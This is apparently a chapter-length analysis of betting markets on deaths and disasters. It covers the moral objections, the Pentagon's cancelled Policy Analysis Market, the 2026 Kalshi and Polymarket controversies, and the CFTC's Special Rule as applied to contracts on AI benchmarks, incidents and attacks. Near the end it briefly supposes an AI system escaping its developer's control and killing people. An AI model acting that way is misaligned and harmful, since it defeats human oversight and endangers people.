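When Kalshi let people bet on whether Iran's leader would keep power, Senator Chris Murphy objected that "People shouldn't be rooting for people to die because they placed a bet." Boyd (2026) responds in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* that betting on an outcome is different from hoping for it. Someone who has studied the climate may bet on a bad hurricane season because she expects one, without wanting it. And a fan who hopes her team wins doesn't hope that the other side's supporters will be miserable, although she knows they will be.

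Boyd thinks this defence weakens as the harm becomes more direct. Misery among rival fans is a side effect of winning a match, but mass death is hardly a side effect of nuclear war. An AI-assisted attack is like nuclear war in this respect. The blackout contract is more ambiguous, because it pays out on a loss of power, not on the deaths that may follow.

Even there, the objection applies only to traders who hold YES, because those who hold NO gain if the attack doesn't happen. A small bet won't outweigh a trader's other reasons to dread an attack, particularly if she lives nearby. The worry is more serious when the position is large, the victims are strangers, and the trader could help bring about the attack, which a later chapter discusses.

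Inbar and colleagues showed that people condemn bets that give someone a reason to want harm, but not that real bettors come to want it. Pietruska found one trader on the wildfire markets who wrote, "I hope I do lose."

For a benchmark, hoping to win is mostly innocent. Traders who bought Google in November wanted Google to top a table.

### Treating victims as a game

Many people also find it distasteful to bet that nobody will die, and the reason can't be that the bettor profits from death or wishes for it. Boyd appeals to Kant's principle that one must not use people merely as a means. On this view, a trader who bets on whether strangers will survive treats their lives as a way to make money, whichever side she takes. Boyd recognizes that the principle might also condemn sports betting, and so argues more narrowly that bets on death and destruction show a callousness that bets on basketball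 do not.

Philosophers have made the case more generally. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that different goods should be valued in different ways, and that markets treat things as objects for use even when they call for respect or love. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), argues that buying and selling something can corrupt it by changing how people regard it, and he applies this argument to bets on death. In Pietruska's version, disaster markets turn collective suffering into individual financial risk, so bettors stop seeing the victims as members of the same society.

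Consent doesn't answer this charge. Roth recounts how French authorities banned dwarf tossing as an affront to dignity. A performer with dwarfism who earned his living from it replied that dignity consists in having a job, but the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with France. The performer had at least agreed to take part, whereas the victims of a future cyberattack haven't agreed to let anyone bet on it.

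In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They think whether a sale expresses disrespect is largely a matter of convention, which a society can revise if it does too much harm. Epidemiologists are paid to forecast deaths every winter, and people don't find this insulting.

But their salary doesn't rise when more people die. The unpaid version of a bet is one with no money at stake, such as an office game of guessing the death toll of an attack. Most people would probably find that callous too. If so, Brennan and Jaworski are right that money isn't the problem, but the bet may still be unacceptable.

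There is little evidence that betting on disasters makes people more callous. Pietruska quotes a wildfire comment that reads "Burn baby burn", and others that rebuke such talk. People also write cruel things about disasters on sites that have no betting, so the comments can't show that betting caused the cruelty. The objection barely applies to bets on benchmarks, because a test score has no victims to disrespect.

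### Taking money from people who misjudge the odds

Roth's worry about coercing the poor doesn't apply well to these markets, because people don't need to bet on a cyberattack to cover basic expenses. A better version is that exchanges profit from people who misjudge the odds. Three-quarters of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that these bets are a form of gambling, and over four-fifths want similar protections to those for gambling, according to the National Council on Problem Gambling's *National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections* (2026). Politico found that 12% of adults under 35 had placed such a bet, twice the share of adults overall.

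The usual reply, that adults may spend their money as they like, is less convincing for contracts that sell for a few cents, because Kalshi's buyers lost most of what they spent on such long shots. Most disaster contracts would sell at those prices. A sponsor's subsidy wouldn't protect naive traders from well-informed ones.

The risk of exploiting bettors is not a reason to single out disaster markets. Someone who bets on next month's top AI model may be trading against the developer's own staff and can lose just as much. Sports betting presumably accounts for most of the money and most of the harm to gamblers. A ban on disaster contracts would therefore do little to reduce exploitation, whereas limits on stakes and advertising would address it in all these markets.

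### Would the information save lives?

The main argument for allowing the bets is that everyone can use the price. A Polymarket spokesperson told Reuters that over 90% of visits to the site are to view markets rather than to trade. The Coalition for Political Forecasting, a nonprofit that campaigns for looser rules, describes real-money markets as tools that help people navigate an uncertain future. But viewing a price can save lives only if it leads someone to act differently.

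Suppose the blackout would kill 100 people, and a grid planner could halve its probability by spending $30 million. If she values each life at $10 million, halving a 2% risk is worth $10 million and halving a 10% risk is worth $50 million. She should spend the money only if the risk is above 6%. A price move from 1% to 2% would not change her decision, so it matters little here that markets are bad at such distinctions. A well-founded move from 2% to 10% would lead her to spend the money, saving five lives on average.

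This argument is reasonable if three conditions hold. The price must be more accurate than the advice the planner could get without a market, a comparison for a later chapter. She must see the price in time to act and have something to spend the money on. Traders must also have a reason to warn her even though a successful warning would lose them money. If she cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the value of a YES contract falls from 10 cents to 5. Tetlock and colleagues' results also suggest that a planner who publicly calculated whether to pay for protection would attract outrage even if she then paid for it.

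The argument for betting and the objections to it are both weak when the bet is on an AI benchmark. Knowing which company will top a leaderboard doesn't save anyone. A market on when AI will be able to carry out a given type of cyberattack looks more valuable, because defenders could prepare in advance and no contract would pay out because someone was hurt.

### Without the money

An unpaid forecaster takes nobody's savings and earns nothing from a death, so the objections to exploitation and profit do not apply. She can still be accused of callousness, depending on how and why she makes the forecast. A play-money contest over the number of deaths is much easier to call disrespectful than a public estimate that helps hospitals plan.

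People can also still hope for disaster, because they compete for reputation as well as cash. Suppose that in a forecasting tournament Ann gives an attack a 5% chance and Ben gives it 1%. If no attack happens, Ann's Brier score (lower is better) is worse than Ben's by 0.0024. If one happens, hers is better by 0.0776. If the organisers reward whoever finishes ahead, Ann has the same kind of reason to want an attack as someone who bought YES. If they instead pay each forecaster according to her own score, Ann does far better without an attack (0.0025, against 0.9025 with one), and anyone else who puts the chance below 50% also does better without one.

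## What happened when markets on war and death were opened?

The US Defense Department paid for the best-known attempt to forecast political violence with a market, and cancelled it in July 2003 before it opened. The project began with Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation. In 2000 he persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, to test whether markets that had predicted elections and film sales could also answer questions the government cared about. Hanson gives an insider's account in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

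Two small firms won grants in December 2001. One, Net Exchange, brought in Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University and named its project the Policy Analysis Market (PAM). In 2002 DARPA moved the wider programme, later called FutureMAP, into an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for the Iran–Contra arms scandal of the 1980s. The office also housed Total Information Awareness, a data-mining project that some senators were already trying to stop.

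### What the designers planned

PAM was to cover eight nations, mostly in the Middle East. For each nation and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast US economic output, world trade, US military casualties, Western casualties from terrorism, and a few subjects the team had not yet chosen. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would judge how much instability had occurred.

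The designers were most interested in combinations of events, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how those changes would affect oil prices. But when a small group trades on many combinations, each one gets few trades. In the first trial, a dozen students traded with real money for a few days and made only about a dozen trades. In later experiments, six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions, and an automated market maker produced the most accurate results. The market maker needed a subsidy, and the team had budgeted only $50,000, so each bet was limited to a few tens of dollars.

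Trading was to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open to the public on 1 January 2004.

### What the senators described

At a news conference on 28 July, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project as a waste of money and morally wrong (Wyden and Dorgan, 2003, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*). Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The senators showed reporters sample contracts from PAM's website, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a missile attack by North Korea. In a Senate speech the same day, Dorgan gave another example, a bioterrorist attack on Israel (Dorgan, 2003, *DARPA and the Futures Market*).

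Hanson denies that the team planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The president of Net Exchange had added the Arafat and North Korea examples for colour to a faint sample screen in the website's background. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) partly support Hanson in *Prediction Markets*, writing that the proposed contracts were based mainly on indices of matters such as economic health and civil stability, but might have extended to specific events. So the senators exaggerated how central assassinations were to the plan, but they did not invent the examples. DARPA itself had used the example of a bioweapons attack on Israel to explain FutureMAP to Congress that May.

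The senators also warned that terrorists could bet on attacks they were about to commit and use the winnings to pay for more. The limit on bets makes this implausible. In Wyden's example, contracts cost 5 cents and pay $1, so a $30 bet would buy 600 contracts and earn at most $570 in profit. A group could perhaps have opened many accounts, since Wyden understood the website to require only a user name and some money. Even then, its winnings would have had to come from the $50,000 subsidy and other people's small bets.

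Based on the website, Wyden and Dorgan expected live trading by 1 October and as many as 10,000 traders by January. They said the $8 million the administration had requested was for continuing PAM, but it was for all of FutureMAP over two years. By Wyden's count, DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM and planned to spend about $149,000 more. Both senators assured reporters that the government would not be paying the winners, overlooking a planned public subsidy for traders that would have helped their case.

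Wyden said openly that the senators' statement relied "on the Web site alone" and that DARPA had never answered an earlier letter asking for details. Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true, or whether it could drop the most offensive parts.

### Cancelled by Tuesday

DARPA defended itself in a statement that Monday, although Hanson recalls that it said nothing in its own defence. *Bets Off on Terror Futures Index* (2003) quotes the statement, which argued that markets could reveal "dispersed and even hidden information". Somebody took the sample screen off the website within hours of the press conference.

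Neither step helped. *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (Mark, 2003) reports that John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, told a hearing on Tuesday morning that he had contacted the programme's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to end it. Hanson says the secretary of defense announced the decision, while Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) says DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, withdrew the agency. In all three accounts, the Pentagon made the decision under pressure from senators who voted on its budget. Nextgov adds that a betting exchange, TradeSports, was soon taking bets on whether Poindexter would still have a job at the end of August.

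Moral disgust was probably only one cause of the cancellation. The Senate had already voted to cut off money for Poindexter's entire office over privacy, though the House had not yet agreed. In his office's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the cancellation as a step towards closing all of Total Information Awareness. A market on Middle Eastern instability might have lasted longer if a less unpopular office had run it and chosen less sensational examples.

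Hanson later tried to find out which side better-informed journalists took. *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market* covers 396 articles, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *terrorism futures*. Independent raters scored each article's attitude to PAM on a seven-point scale, according to Econlib's *Terrorism Betting Markets*. Articles were more favourable if they mentioned somebody with first-hand knowledge, appeared later, ran longer, reported news rather than opinion, or came from a more prestigious or less frequent publication. Hanson's model predicts that a 2,000-word news article would give a solidly favourable impression if it cited an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly 100 days after the story broke.

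These signs are only indirect measures of knowledge. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the project's own staff, so articles that quoted them would naturally be more favourable. Late articles may also have been favourable because writers wanted something new to say, and Hanson was defending his own project. The result is more useful as evidence about timing, because the kind of article most likely to favour PAM appeared months after the Pentagon had cancelled it.

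### The supreme leader's exit

The next large test came with the war in Iran. In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under its rules, if he left office solely because he died, each contract would pay its last traded price before the death, instead of the market resolving to "yes". Kalshi wanted to avoid offering a bet on assassination, which US law lets the regulator prohibit.

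A rule like this removes death from the forecast. Suppose traders see a 1% chance that Khamenei resigns or loses power before the deadline, and a 20% chance that he dies first. If p is the fair price in dollars, then p = 0.01 + 0.20p, which gives 1.25 cents. A trader who expected an air strike to kill him would have had no reason to pay much more than that. If his death were certain, any price would satisfy the equation, because each contract would be worth whatever somebody had last paid for it.

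US and Israeli strikes that began soon after midnight, New York time, on 28 February killed Khamenei. O'Boyle (2026) recounts in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* that Kalshi kept its market on his removal open that Saturday morning and displayed it on its front page. Kalshi then announced that it would use the last price before "confirmed reports" of his death. Because the reports were still unconfirmed, traders could apparently raise their own payout by bidding up the price. Kalshi advertised in a post that the odds of his removal had reached 68%, and its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, shared it.

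A second clarification moved the cut-off back to the time of death. In the end, Kalshi used the price from before the strikes and refunded all fees and all purchases made after the strikes began. Kalshi made every decision itself, in a process that took about 19 hours from the halt in trading to the formal close. Mansour put the company's loss at $2.2 million.

Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) puts trading in the Khamenei market at more than $54 million. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts it at roughly $21.7 million. Kalshi also offered bets on Khamenei in a broader market on world leaders, which may explain part of the difference.

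Kalshi's own customers were the angriest, because they wanted to be paid when Khamenei died. Some disputed Mansour's assurance that nobody had lost money, and traders filed a class action in California, according to Value the Markets' *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over Khamenei Prediction Market*. Mansour insisted that the rules had never changed but conceded, as DL News reports, that Kalshi should present such markets differently. On 2 March the company filed an amendment that added the death rule to its general rulebook and let Kalshi halt trading when it reasonably believes a death is imminent.

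Other exchanges treated the same death differently. Gemini, which the CFTC also regulates, offered contracts on whether Khamenei would remain leader and settled them as NO. PredictIt, a smaller US site operating under a special exemption, paid YES on his leaving office. Polymarket's offshore site counted death as leaving, though traders argued over whether enough credible reports had appeared by the deadline. Kalshi's caution may have been sensible, but evidently not every US exchange thought the law required it.

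Kalshi's amendment applies to contracts whose main subject is a person. It would cover a market on whether the head of an AI company will leave, but probably not one on a blackout.

### A 22% chance, then no market

On 3 March, three days after the first strikes on Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation in 2026. After a backlash, the company deleted the post and took down the market the same day. No official seems to have ordered this, although six Democratic senators had written to the CFTC the week before, asking it to ban contracts tied to an individual's death.

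The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) found at least $650,000 in trading on a saved copy of the page, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports close to a million. The saved copy may have been older. The disagreement over how long the market was open is harder to explain. 404 Media says it was up for a few hours, but O'Boyle describes a long-running market that became controversial only when the war made people think of real deaths. If O'Boyle is right, a question that people had tolerated became unacceptable because of the news and one advertisement.

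The 22% was the traders' estimate of the chance of a nuclear test or attack, but a reader who saw only the post could easily have taken it for the chance of nuclear war.

### The missing airman

Iran shot down two US military planes on Friday 3 April, and one American was still missing into the weekend. Polymarket opened a market on when the United States would confirm the crew's rescue. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman and former Marine, wrote that the missing person could be a neighbour or relative and called the bets "DISGUSTING". Polymarket removed the market that weekend and apologised, saying "It should not have been posted" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

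People who bought YES would have profited from a prompt rescue, so their bets gave them no reason to hope for a death. The market still offended people, which fits the objection that betting on strangers' survival is callous whichever side one takes.

Moulton was not satisfied and pointed out that more than 200 other markets on the war were still open. Defector's *Polymarket apologizes for taking bets on American pilots downed over Iran* found the rescue market listed alongside bets on Iran losing an oil-exporting island and on Hezbollah attacks, and concluded that people objected to this one because it involved American service members.

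In October, Polymarket was slower to withdraw a market on whether prosecutors would bring felony sex-crime charges against any of seven men accused of assaulting or exploiting a Cornell student. The men deny the allegations. Cohen (2026) reports in *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students* that the market ran for about three weeks and drew more than $450,000. Polymarket withdrew it after press coverage and online criticism, some of it aimed at the athletes and actors in the company's advertisements.

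### Grim questions that lasted

Many markets on suffering have caused no comparable trouble. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange began listing hurricane futures in 2007, less than two years after Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people. For several seasons, the University of Iowa ran an influenza market in which health workers traded with grant money. Metaculus has collected forecasts on nuclear war and other global catastrophes since 2018, and Manifold's questions about AI killing much of humanity remain small and attract little attention.

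| Market | Real money | Identifiable victims | Publicity | Sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, 2003 | Planned, small bets | In the examples | Senators' press conference | US government | Pentagon cancelled it in a day |
| Nuclear detonation, 2026 | Yes | No | Polymarket's own post | Polymarket | Removed the same day |
| Khamenei out, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Front page, world news | Kalshi | Pre-strike price, refunds |
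| Khamenei out, 2026 | Yes | Yes | World news | Polymarket | Stayed up; death counted |
| Downed airmen, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Congressman's post | Polymarket | Removed within days, apology |
| Cornell case, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Press, petition | Polymarket | Removed after three weeks |
| Hurricane futures | Yes | No | Little | Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Lasted |
| Influenza | Yes, from grants | No | Little | University of Iowa | Ran for several seasons |
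| Nuclear war and other catastrophes | No | No | Little | Metaculus | Lasted |
| AI killing much of humanity | No | No | Little | Manifold users | Lasted |

Publicity best distinguishes the markets that sponsors removed or cancelled from those they did not. Every removed or cancelled market had just attracted national attention, while the hurricane, influenza, Metaculus and Manifold questions had attracted little. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is nuclear war, which had a question on both Polymarket and Metaculus. Polymarket's involved money and an advertisement, Metaculus's involved neither, and only Polymarket's was taken down.

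Real money alone can't doom a market, since hurricane futures involve plenty of it. But hurricanes are natural, and the polls in the last chapter suggested that deliberate harm may offend people more than natural harm does.

Identifiable victims also matter, but their effect depends on who they are. Polymarket kept a market that paid out when an enemy leader died and dropped one on the rescue of an American. It also gave up little money by removing markets. Michigan Public reports half a billion dollars of trading on Polymarket over when US forces would bomb Iran, roughly 500 times the higher figure for the nuclear market, and those bets survived heavy criticism. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has summed up the company's war markets as "more money, more problems". Sponsors chose to make each of these closures, so a market's survival probably depends largely on what its sponsor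 would lose by keeping it. The Pentagon stood to lose goodwill in Congress over a project that had cost it less than a million dollars.

These cases are few and aren't a random sample. Removed markets make news much more often than markets that close quietly or run without complaint. All the unpaid questions in the table are also obscure and have no identifiable victims, so we can't tell from them whether an unpaid forecast would survive a scandal. A well-publicised play-money market on a missing airman would be a better test, but the table doesn't include one.

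### How AI questions would probably fare

This part is all inference, because there seems to be no record of an exchange removing an AI market in response to moral outrage.

Markets on capability milestones look safest. Most of these markets would probably stay open after a disaster, as Polymarket's war markets did, except for bets on the model that caused it. In June, people bet on when Claude Fable 5 would return to US customers. People would see a similar market very differently if the model had just shut down a hospital.

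Whether a market on an AI incident survives depends a lot on what the contract measures. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Polymarket users bet on how many acres would burn. One professor called turning such events into gambling "Capital-E Evil", but Rogelberg mentions no removal. A contract on an AI incident's insured losses or hours of downtime could probably last too. A contract on deaths might survive on Manifold as long as few people noticed it. If a real-money market opened after an accident on how many of the missing would be found alive, it would probably be taken down within a day or two.

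Misuse is riskier for the sponsor because somebody intends the harm. At 2 cents, the blackout contract from the first chapter would be easy to ignore. But if the price jumped to 22 cents and someone posted it, or if an actual attack harmed identifiable people, the sponsor would be tempted to remove the contract just as utilities most needed the forecast. The grid planner in the last chapter would pay for protection only if the risk rose above 6%, so she needs to see the kind of jump that makes headlines. Coplan says people in the Middle East have told him they check Polymarket to decide whether to sleep near a bomb shelter. He has an obvious interest in telling that story, but if it is true, removing a market during a war takes away information people use to stay safe.

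Questions about human extinction have lasted on unpaid sites partly because they don't single out particular victims. They would probably stay there even after a smaller AI disaster. People might find a real-money version too absurd to be offensive until an exchange advertised a high price. If an AI disaster had already killed thousands, that advertisement would probably provoke at least as much anger as the nuclear one did.

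Sponsors won't always make the final decision on these markets. *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a 90-day review for contracts on subjects such as terrorism and war. The next chapter covers what that means for AI.

A sponsor could lower the risk of outrage by leaving real people out of its examples, explaining before the first trade what happens if someone dies, and not advertising the price. It could also show the price only to the officials who need it. PAM's designers considered running their markets inside government agencies, but chose public ones because moving money between agencies raised legal problems and no single agency was interested enough to take part. They also worried that too few people would trade for the test to be meaningful, and a closed market would probably attract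 even fewer.

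## Would the law allow a market on an AI disaster?

US law would probably let a federally licensed exchange list a market on an AI accident, even one that kills thousands of people, but not a market on an AI-assisted attack. The difference comes from a provision of the 2010 Dodd–Frank financial reforms called the Special Rule. It lets the CFTC bar event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, a list that doesn't include accidents.

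Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, described a broader aim. She told the Senate it would prevent markets that "would allow citizens to profit from devastating events" and stop people from gambling through futures markets. But the statute doesn't mention devastation, and the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal behind the new rule, gives her speech little weight.

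Congress could have banned disaster contracts outright, as it has banned futures on onions and on films' box-office receipts. The CFTC approved box-office contracts in June 2010, and Dodd–Frank prohibited them a month later. But US law leaves contracts on terrorism to the CFTC's judgement.

### From a flat ban to a case-by-case test

In 2011 the CFTC turned that judgement into what looked like a flat ban, telling exchanges not to list any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the listed activities. The law firm Cahill notes that the agency neither defined the activities nor required the public-interest analysis the statute calls for, so nearly every attempt to apply the ban caused a dispute. The CFTC now maintains that the ban was never automatic. When it blocked election contracts from the exchange Nadex in 2012 and from Kalshi in 2023, it made a specific finding each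 time that they were contrary to the public interest.

Kalshi sued the CFTC. The CFTC argued that "gaming" meant betting on anything, but in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb pointed out that this would bring every event contract under the Special Rule. She ruled that the rule depends on the event people bet on, and that an election is neither a game nor a crime, so she didn't need to consider the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

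While that case was still in court, the CFTC proposed a stricter rule that would have automatically treated any contract involving a listed activity as contrary to the public interest. Under a new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that proposal in February 2026, proposed a case-by-case test in June, and approved the final version on 4 December. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so it won't apply to exchanges before February 2027.

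### What counts as "involving" terrorism or crime

Under the new test, a contract involves a listed activity only if an event within that activity determines how the contract settles. For example, a contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would affect the amount. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the final rule keeps this definition of "involves" from the June proposal.

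Official acts fall outside the test even when a crime prompts them. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether a court convicts Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. Fraud is unlawful, but the contract settles on the court's judgment, which is lawful. Similarly, a contract on whether the government tightens airport screening doesn't involve terrorism.

The June proposal's treatment of cyberattacks also matters a lot for AI. The CFTC counted a cyberattack as terrorism if it causes substantial destruction or disruption, involves coercion or intimidation, and has some connection to a political or social group or ideology. Its example was a state-sponsored or politically motivated attack that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours.

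The agency also proposed to stop exchanges from avoiding the Special Rule through vague wording. A contract would count as involving terrorism, war or assassination if such an event could settle it, unless its terms exclude that possibility. For instance, a contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date would involve assassination unless its terms counted only causes such as resignation, electoral defeat or natural death.

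It is unclear whether the CFTC kept these two points, because neither Gayed nor CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) mentions them in describing the final rule. The definition the CFTC kept is compatible with both, so the June examples are still the best guide to how it would treat AI contracts.

### Five AI contracts

| Contract | Closest example in the June proposal | Does the Special Rule apply? |
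|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a stated benchmark score | None | Probably not |
| A developer reports an AI incident to a regulator | Tighter airport screening | Probably not |
| A government orders a halt to AI training | Tighter airport screening | Probably not |
| Attackers use AI to cut power to a million people | Cyberattack on New York's electricity | Yes, and a ban is very likely |
| AI causes 1,000 deaths, cause unspecified | Maduro leaves office, cause unspecified | Probably, unless the exchange rewords it |

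Gaming is the only listed activity that comes close to covering a market on an AI's benchmark score. The CFTC proposed to define gaming as an activity with rules that people typically do for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable results depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Testing a model on programming problems doesn't fit that definition. A chess match between an AI and a grandmaster might, but the CFTC seems willing to allow most bets on the overall result of a contest.

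Filing an incident report is lawful, even if the incident was a crime. The Special Rule could still apply to a contract on whether a company will miss a legally required reporting deadline, because missing it would be unlawful. Even if the rule doesn't apply, the exchange must certify that the contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation, which is difficult if one company decides whether to file.

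**A halt to training.** A government order is an official act, and the CFTC also places the passage of laws outside the Special Rule. But the exchange would have to name the order in the contract. If the contract covered only whether training at a certain data centre will stop by June, a missile strike could decide the outcome. In the CFTC's parallel example, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants remain functional involves war, but one on whether they are demolished under a government order or a diplomatic deal does not.

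The blackout contract from the first chapter covers an attack on the grid. If the attack takes place in the United States, the attackers' motive hardly matters, because sabotaging a power grid is a crime and unlawful activity is a separate item on the list. Requiring a government agency to confirm the attack doesn't help either, since the CFTC's New York example also relied on a federal agency to say who was responsible.

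An exchange could instead list a contract on whether that agency will issue an emergency order about AI-assisted attacks on the grid. This contract would fall outside the Special Rule, by analogy with airport screening. But its price would probably rise on much of the same news, and its buyers would still profit if an attack led to the order. The CFTC's distinction therefore depends more on a contract's wording than on whether traders gain from harm.

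A contract on whether AI will kill 1,000 people involves terrorism under the June approach, because a terrorist could use AI to do it. The exchange could fix that by counting only accidents, as the Manifold question on 500 deaths does, but the price would then exclude the risk of an attack. If traders see a 3% chance of an accident on that scale and a separate 2% chance of an attack, the contract should trade at about 3 cents rather than 5. After a disaster, somebody would also have to decide whether it was deliberate.

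The CFTC's examples leave some doubt about this last contract. War could change both the flow of oil through Hormuz and the state of Iran's uranium plants, but the agency says only the contract on the plants involves war, because the volume of oil is a measurement of commercial shipping. An exchange might try to describe a count of people killed by AI as a neutral measurement too, though that looks much less like ordinary commerce.

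Contracts on crime statistics may be a better way to forecast misuse. The CFTC was willing to accept contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period, because they can help insurers and don't reward any particular crime. A contract on the number of AI-assisted frauds reported across the United States in a year could qualify. It could show whether criminals were getting more out of AI, though it would reveal nothing about a single catastrophic attack.

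### Weighing the public interest

When a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC still has to decide whether it is contrary to the public interest. The agency proposed to count in a contract's favour its usefulness for hedging, any information it gives people making economic decisions, and its contribution to responsible innovation. It would count against the contract a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement terms, opportunities to misuse inside information, and doubts about whether the exchange can police the trading.

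The agency described this as a balance in which no single factor is decisive. But it had largely decided in advance against contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, writing that all such contracts are "highly likely to be against the public interest". It took nearly the same view of contracts on specific federal crimes.

It gave several reasons. People planning an attack could buy NO to make the attack look unlikely and draw attention away from the target. Others could commit violence to win a bet. Someone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it. The price would also contain little information, because the people who know most about an attack usually can't legally trade.

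The last reason is convincing for a bet on whether a particular building will be attacked next week, but less so for the blackout contract, which runs to the end of 2027. The chance of an AI-assisted blackout depends partly on how capable AI models become and how well utilities protect themselves, and many people can study both without secret information. Organisations like the hospital in an earlier chapter might also use the contract to hedge, and the CFTC gives significant weight to a real hedging use. An exchange could make that case, but it would have to overcome a strong presumption against the contract.

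### The 90-day review

An exchange can open a market without permission by certifying that its contract follows the rules, and it can list the contract the next business day. If the CFTC wants to review the contract under the Special Rule, it must start within 10 days of the listing and finish within 90 days. CoinLab reports that the final rule includes both limits.

The CFTC's June proposal set out the steps in between:

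| Day of the review | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | CFTC states in writing which activity and which terms concern it |
| 15 | Its staff send the exchange a statement of concerns |
| 30 | Exchange may respond, for example by offering to change the terms |
| 60 | Staff may recommend a decision |
| 70 | Exchange may reply |
| 90 | CFTC may issue an order banning the contract |

If the CFTC issues no order by the last day, the review ends and the exchange may keep the contract. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls these "deemed-concluded consequences". The CFTC can extend the review only if the exchange asks for or agrees to more time.

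The CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review, but can't require it to. The agency acknowledges that people may therefore trade contracts that it later finds contrary to the public interest. Suppose that, after an AI-assisted attack, an exchange opens a market on whether the attackers will strike again within a month. The exchange could take bets, settle them and keep its fees well before day 90 of the review. The review is much more effective against a contract that runs for years, because a ban would close out everyone's positions.

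The 10-day limit creates the opposite problem. The blackout contract might attract no attention in its first 10 days. If its price jumped a year later, the CFTC would apparently be too late to start a review under the Special Rule and would have to find some other violation, such as listing a contract that is too easy to manipulate. For markets like these, fear of bad publicity may still restrain the exchange more than the law does.

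The CFTC has also started to address the publicity. Gayed reports that on 3 December it proposed limits on advertising, influencers who don't disclose that they are paid, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards. Such limits might have discouraged Polymarket's post about a nuclear detonation, although that post was about a price on an offshore site.

### Is the CFTC binding its successors?

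One criticism of the rule is that today's CFTC is using it to constrain future commissioners. The agency has historically had five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Five left during 2025, and Selig began 2026 as the only commissioner, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Under the June proposal, a later commission that wanted to ban a contract would have to explain how its order fits with earlier decisions, or justify the change. It would also inherit the narrow definition of "involve" and deadlines that favour the exchange if the agency is slow.

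Selig presents this permanence as an advantage, calling the rule a "durable, transparent framework". The CFTC argues that if exchanges know the test in advance, they can design better contracts and the agency will have fewer to review. It also argues that a ban has serious consequences for traders and exchanges, so the exchange should get a proper hearing first. The disputes after 2011 support the argument for predictability.

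The criticism is partly right. A future commission can replace the rule, but it would have to propose a new one, consider public comments and defend the result in court. The current CFTC took almost nine months to go from its first request for comments in March to the final rule. During a similar delay, exchanges could list many contracts that the new commissioners disliked.

A predictable test also has a particular drawback for AI, because Congress chose the listed activities in 2010. The Special Rule lets the CFTC add "similar" activities, but only through another rulemaking, and by June 2026 the agency had never done so. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed people without anyone intending it, a contract on the next such event might involve none of the listed activities. Yet most people would probably count such a disaster among the devastating events Lincoln had in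 mind.

### Congress

Some members of Congress want an outright ban. In April 2026 eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, told the CFTC that it already had the power to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military actions, terrorism and sports. Lincoln, who has left the Senate, proposed a narrower ban in her own letter. It would cover contracts on specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people and military operations, but allow contracts that help people manage real economic risks.

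The outcry over bets on the war in Iran also led to bills. Senator Adam Schiff's DEATH BETS Act would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths. Senator Chris Murphy's BETS OFF Act would also cover government actions and events whose outcome someone already knows or controls. Neither seems to have become law, since the CFTC's December rule still rests on the discretion Congress gave it in 2010.

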